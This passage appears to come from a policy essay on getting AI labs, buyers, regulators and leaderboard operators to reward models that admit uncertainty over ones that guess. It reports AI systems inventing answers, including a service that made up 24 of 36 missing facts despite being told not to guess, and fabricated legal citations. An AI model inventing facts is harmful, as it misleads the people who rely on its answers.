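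Askell and colleagues list coordinating on particular benchmarks as a project AI companies could share, if they stay within antitrust law. Antitrust law protects competition that benefits customers, and is typically used against price fixing. A reporting standard gives customers more information and leaves labs free to compete on every number it covers. An agreement not to sell models that guess too readily would be much harder to defend, because the labs would be jointly withholding something some customers want.

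Voluntary standards have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors its program and can impose real sanctions, which the chemical program lacked. Such enforcement matters most if readers look only at accuracy, since each lab would then gain by leaving the agreement.

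A regulator can also impose a rule on every lab at once. Companies sometimes ask for this when they don't want to bear a cost alone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for rules that would make all companies invest in safeguards for facial recognition, but warn that regulators would need detailed knowledge of the technology and that AI companies can move abroad. A limit on wrong answers would be a poor rule because a model that refuses everything would meet it. Requiring labs to publish all three shares avoids that problem and doesn't require the regulator to decide how bad an error is.

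A large buyer, such as a hospital or a government department, can act without anyone's consent. It can write its own penalty into a test, run the test on its own documents and buy the model that does best. Each such buyer gives labs more reason to make models reliable, but a private test helps only those who see the result. The marketplace published its results, including those for three paid services, so other buyers can use them. One of the services, Firecrawl, made up 24 of 36 missing facts despite being told not to guess.

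A few operators have enough influence to keep old benchmarks in place, and the same influence would let them change a great deal quickly. But mistakes spread just as quickly, such as the formula that can lower a model's index score for giving a right answer. New operators could provide some competition. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is building a public benchmark that outsiders can audit, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact has no model to sell, though its benchmark doesn't have an audience yet.

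In the example with the lower start, the weight only has to rise from 0.20 to 0.24 for OpenAI to switch and the others to follow. A few large buyers or one popular leaderboard might raise it that much. If real weights are close to these, it seems better to start with buyers and leaderboard operators than with an agreement among labs, which would take longer and require more legal work.

### Leaving it to buyers

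Coordination may not be necessary. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for an unsafe one or not buy it. A company that sells bad products also loses its reputation and may face lawsuits. If it plans to be in business for a long time, it should therefore invest in reliability without being told to.

Invented answers hurt some buyers, including lawyers, who have good reason to want a model that admits when it doesn't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases.

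Labs also have such models to offer. Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its caution may have lost it some votes on Arena, but it still led the text ranking there that month.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues for changing benchmarks, and says the strongest objection is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taught models to abstain more without any such change. It conjectures in reply that this training works where a model can tell it is unsure and fails where it is confidently wrong. The paper would no longer call new scoring rules necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a benchmark that includes questions nobody could answer from the information given.

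The court cases can support either side. They show that errors are expensive, but the number of cases rose about eightfold in a year when labs were already selling more cautious models. Some of the rise must come from more lawyers using AI and more judges checking citations. Courts also sanctioned the attorneys rather than the labs, so the sanctions affect a lab only if attorneys change models as a result.

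Askell and colleagues doubt that the market alone will be enough for AI, because buyers often can't judge a system's risks and some of the harm falls on others. The town historian faces both problems. She may never discover that the bakery's date is wrong, and her readers will repeat it.

The case for leaving the switch to buyers is that the starting weight in the adoption example is already high enough. That is plausible for law firms and banks, which can test a model before they buy it, but less so for people who ask a chatbot a question and move on. A lab could also sell a cautious version to those firms and banks and leave its chatbot unchanged, so everyone else would still get guesses.
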